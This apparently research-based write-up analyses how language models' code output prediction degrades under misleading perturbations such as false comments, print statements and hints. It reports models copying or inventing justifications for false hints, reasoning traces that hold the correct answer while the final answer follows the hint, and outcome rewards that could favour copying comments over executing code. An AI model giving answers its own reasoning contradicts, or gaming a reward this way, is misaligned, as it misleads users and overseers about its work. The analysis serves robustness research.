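Every perturbation lowered the 17 ordinary models' average accuracy on output prediction when they answered directly within a 200-token limit. The earlier version gives these drops in percentage points.

| Perturbation | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming only | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Rewritten conditions only | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Useless code only | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
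| All three structural changes | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| False print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| False hints | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

Renaming lowered the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash by 16 to 18 points on LiveCodeBench, where function names describe what the functions do. It had little effect on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`. These models evidently got some of their correct answers from the names, much like the models in the CES study that took shortcuts on HumanEval. GPT-5.2, a newer reasoning model, did no worse when Orvalho and Kwiatkowska replaced variable names with random strings.

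The effect of false hints differs most between the benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each lost more than 30 points to them on LiveCodeBench, about two and three times their respective losses on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues think that models accept a hint more readily when the program is too hard for them. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the models' average accuracy on the unperturbed programs was only about five points lower on LiveCodeBench. A model that answers directly from a descriptive name may also be guessing already, so a hint easily changes its answer.

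Asking the models to reason step by step greatly raised their accuracy on the unperturbed programs, for example from 68.8% to 91.8% for GPT-4o. It also made most of them less sensitive to perturbations. The next table shows the average share of accuracy that the models lost across the two benchmarks.

| Perturbation | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| All three structural changes | 24.6% | 14.6% |
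| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| False hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the models most against misleading hints. A hint is about the program's final output, so a model that works through the program can compare the hint with its own result. Reasoning helped least against print statements with false messages, perhaps because these affect the model before it reaches a result. Lam and colleagues report that models often incorporate the printed message into their reasoning when they reach that line. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 32% of its accuracy to these print statements when it answered directly and 42% when it reasoned step by step.

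Telling models to ignore comments can remove some of the remaining sensitivity. Lam and colleagues repeated part of the test on LiveCodeBench with a prompt that told three of the models to ignore comments and other non-code elements. This changed the accuracy of direct answers by at most two points. For step-by-step answers, false comments had lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction raised it to 82.1%. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B had lost only 5 to 7 points and regained at most 2. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore simulate many of the programs it had got wrong, but it did not separate the comments from the code unless the prompt told it to.

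False text does not always lower the score. When models answered directly, false comments raised their accuracy on input prediction by a relative 4.2%, and false print statements raised it by 1.1%. Many inputs can be correct, so a model can succeed by finding one that avoids most of the program. Suppose the model must find a list for which the largest-element function returns 0, and a comment falsely states that the loop never runs. A model that follows the comment may answer with the empty list, which is correct. Lam and colleagues therefore do not count these gains as better understanding.

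### Reasoning models

Lam and colleagues tested o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Without perturbations, each predicted between 93% and 100% of the outputs correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on CRUXEval and, after the slash, on LiveCodeBench. The last column shows the change in average reasoning length on LiveCodeBench, in tokens, when the program contained a false hint.

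| Model | Structural | False comments | False prints | False hints | Tokens, normal → hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | −1.8 / −0.6 | −4.3 / −12.3 | −1.0 / −3.6 | −10.9 / −19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | +0.1 / −0.2 | −3.5 / −5.6 | +0.9 / −0.6 | −13.1 / −28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.3 / −1.3 | −3.4 / −2.7 | −0.4 / −0.4 | −2.3 / −0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | −0.9 / −0.2 | −3.1 / −4.6 | −1.1 / −1.9 | −0.8 / −1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

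Clutter hardly affected the reasoning models' accuracy, but they used more tokens on cluttered programs. R1's traces on LiveCodeBench grew from 906 to 1,618 tokens when the programs had the structural changes. Unlike the ordinary models with step-by-step prompts, the reasoning models handled false print statements better than false comments. Lam and colleagues suggest that reasoning models treat comments as authoritative but recognise printed text as irrelevant.

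R1 and QwQ-32B nearly always rejected false hints, but their traces were two to three times as long on average. The hints often misled o3-mini, and more so at greater effort. At high effort, it answered every unperturbed LiveCodeBench question correctly, but got 28.4% of them wrong when they contained a hint. Some of those failures may come from the limit of 20,000 tokens that Lam and colleagues set for o3-mini. But its traces averaged 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% of them can have reached the limit, and at least a third of the wrong answers have another cause. The model may have used the extra reasoning to justify the hint, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI withholds o3-mini's raw traces.

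These results also allow a comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which CoRE did not include. V3 reasoned step by step because it was prompted to, and R1 because it was trained to. The percentages below are relative losses over both benchmarks, with R1's weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Perturbation | DeepSeek-V3, step by step | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three structural changes | 10.0% | 1.3% |
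| False comments | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| False print statements | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| False hints | 3.5% | 1.7% |

R1 was much more robust than V3, which suggests that its training made it better at following the code itself, but the comparison has flaws. V3 was limited to 2,000 tokens, and R1's traces were often that long or longer when the program contained a hint. R1's training was not all reinforcement learning, and V3 went through further training of its own. Both models may also have seen the two benchmarks. Perturbations don't change the correct output, so remembering the answer would help a model resist them.

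*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same perturbations to output prediction on newer programs from the practice sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. Lam also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check of CodeCrash. The average decline was 14.1%, compared with 23.2% in CodeCrash, but the two studies used different models and programs. *TREAT* evaluates 26 models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its unperturbed code reasoning questions, which combine input and output prediction, 11 models scored between 88% and 98%, and the other 15 between 29% and 64%. The 11 high scorers can all write a long trace before answering. Since ordinary and reasoning models responded so differently in CodeCrash, the 14.1% average can't be taken as an estimate for GPT-5 or any other reasoning model.

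### Reasoning collapse under a false hint

In a few cases, QwQ-32B neither accepted nor rejected the hint, and its reasoning collapsed. Lam and colleagues divided one such trace into six stages by hand. The program returns −1, but the hint, placed in a comment, gives 12. The model first simulates the program and correctly gets −1. After reaching the comment, it rechecks its result by simulating the program again. When it still gets −1, it tries one possibility after another to reach 12 and writes explanations that have no basis in the code. It ends by repeating "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. QwQ-32B's longest trace was 32,769 tokens, one more than 2¹⁵, so a length limit probably cut it off.

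The largest-element function shows why rechecking does not end such a loop. Suppose a hint gives the function's output for [3, 1, 4, 2] as 3. The model writes the states 3, 3, 4 and 4 and gets 4. A recheck gives 4 again, so the conflict with the hint remains. Rechecking could resolve the conflict if the model had miscalculated, but its simulation was right from the start, so it can finish only by deciding that the hint is wrong.

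Reasoning collapse was rare and happened only in QwQ-32B, on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions with a hint (0.8%). On the 800 CRUXEval questions with a hint, QwQ-32B's longest trace was 18,759 tokens, and R1's longest on either benchmark was 16,021. Some of o3-mini's traces reached 20,000 tokens at high effort, but on CRUXEval this also happened without any perturbation, and the text of those traces is hidden. Lam and colleagues sampled one response per question, so it is unclear whether the same four questions would cause a collapse again.

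The four collapses do not explain why QwQ-32B's traces were so long in general. Even if all four were as long as the longest, the average over the other 475 questions would still be about 3,470 tokens, compared with 1,518 for the unperturbed programs. But the collapses may explain most of its lost accuracy, because its one-point drop on LiveCodeBench is a net loss of five correct answers.

Lam and colleagues describe the collapse as cognitive dissonance, a term from psychology for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Their evidence that the model increasingly lost confidence is that the running total of words such as "hmm", "wait" and "perhaps" fits a quadratic curve almost perfectly (R² = 0.9991). This evidence is weaker than the close fit suggests, because a running total can only rise, so a smooth curve usually fits it closely, and the frequency of these words does not directly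 measure confidence. The trace does show that the model computed the right answer early and failed to settle on it.

The similarly named *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) concerns a different task, generating code from problem statements that the researchers altered.

### Which failures an outcome reward could discourage

A model given a false hint may follow it, invent steps to justify it, or resist it only after long reasoning. The first two can occur in the same trace. Lam and colleagues show one by Qwen2.5-72B in which false text first distracts the model, which then contrives an explanation for the hint. Drops in accuracy don't distinguish these two behaviors, because both produce a wrong answer.

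The effect of an outcome reward on these failures depends on whether the hints in the training programs are false. Suppose a model writes four traces for the largest-element function during GRPO training. The first simulates the run and ignores the hint. The second also simulates the run, but rechecks it many times because of the hint before giving the simulated result. The third copies the hint. The fourth invents a reason for the hint, such as that the loop stops after the second element. The four traces would receive the following advantages.

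| Trace | False hint (3) | True hint (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates the run and ignores the hint | +1 | 0 |
| Simulates the run and rechecks it many times | +1 | 0 |
| Copies the hint | −1 | 0 |
| Invents steps that lead to the hint | −1 | 0 |

The reward discourages both copying and invented justifications when the hint is false, but when the hint is true, all four answers are correct and the group has no effect on the model. True hints can even encourage copying if the model sometimes simulates programs incorrectly. If the model simulates a program correctly 90% of the time and the comments in the training programs are right 95% of the time, copying the comment earns more reward than executing the code. Wen and colleagues' assumption fails here because invalid traces reach the correct answer more often than valid ones. On programs with deliberately false comments, executing the code would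 earn more reward than copying.

A reward on the program states, like Wang and colleagues', would discourage invented steps in either case, if those steps include a false state at a point the reward checks.

An outcome reward doesn't discourage a model from struggling at length before it reaches the right answer. It may even make heavy rechecking more common, which would fit the behaviour of R1 and QwQ-32B. A penalty on length would shorten the traces, but it might also remove some of the rechecking that lets these models reject a false hint. A full collapse earns no reward, but the model can only learn from this if collapses happen in training, and they may rarely happen if the training programs contain no false hints.

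A model could also simulate a program correctly and still report the hinted answer. *TREAT* and CodeCrash do not measure this, but *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* found a similar effect when users repeatedly pushed back on correct answers to general knowledge and mathematics questions. When a model gave in and changed its answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still held the correct answer about half the time if it wrote a reasoning trace, compared with 11–15% of the time if it did not. The effect was strong in Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b and weak in a Gemma 4 model. If a false hint in a program had the same effect, the trace would read 3, 3, 4, 4 and the answer would be 3, which an outcome reward would treat like a copying error.
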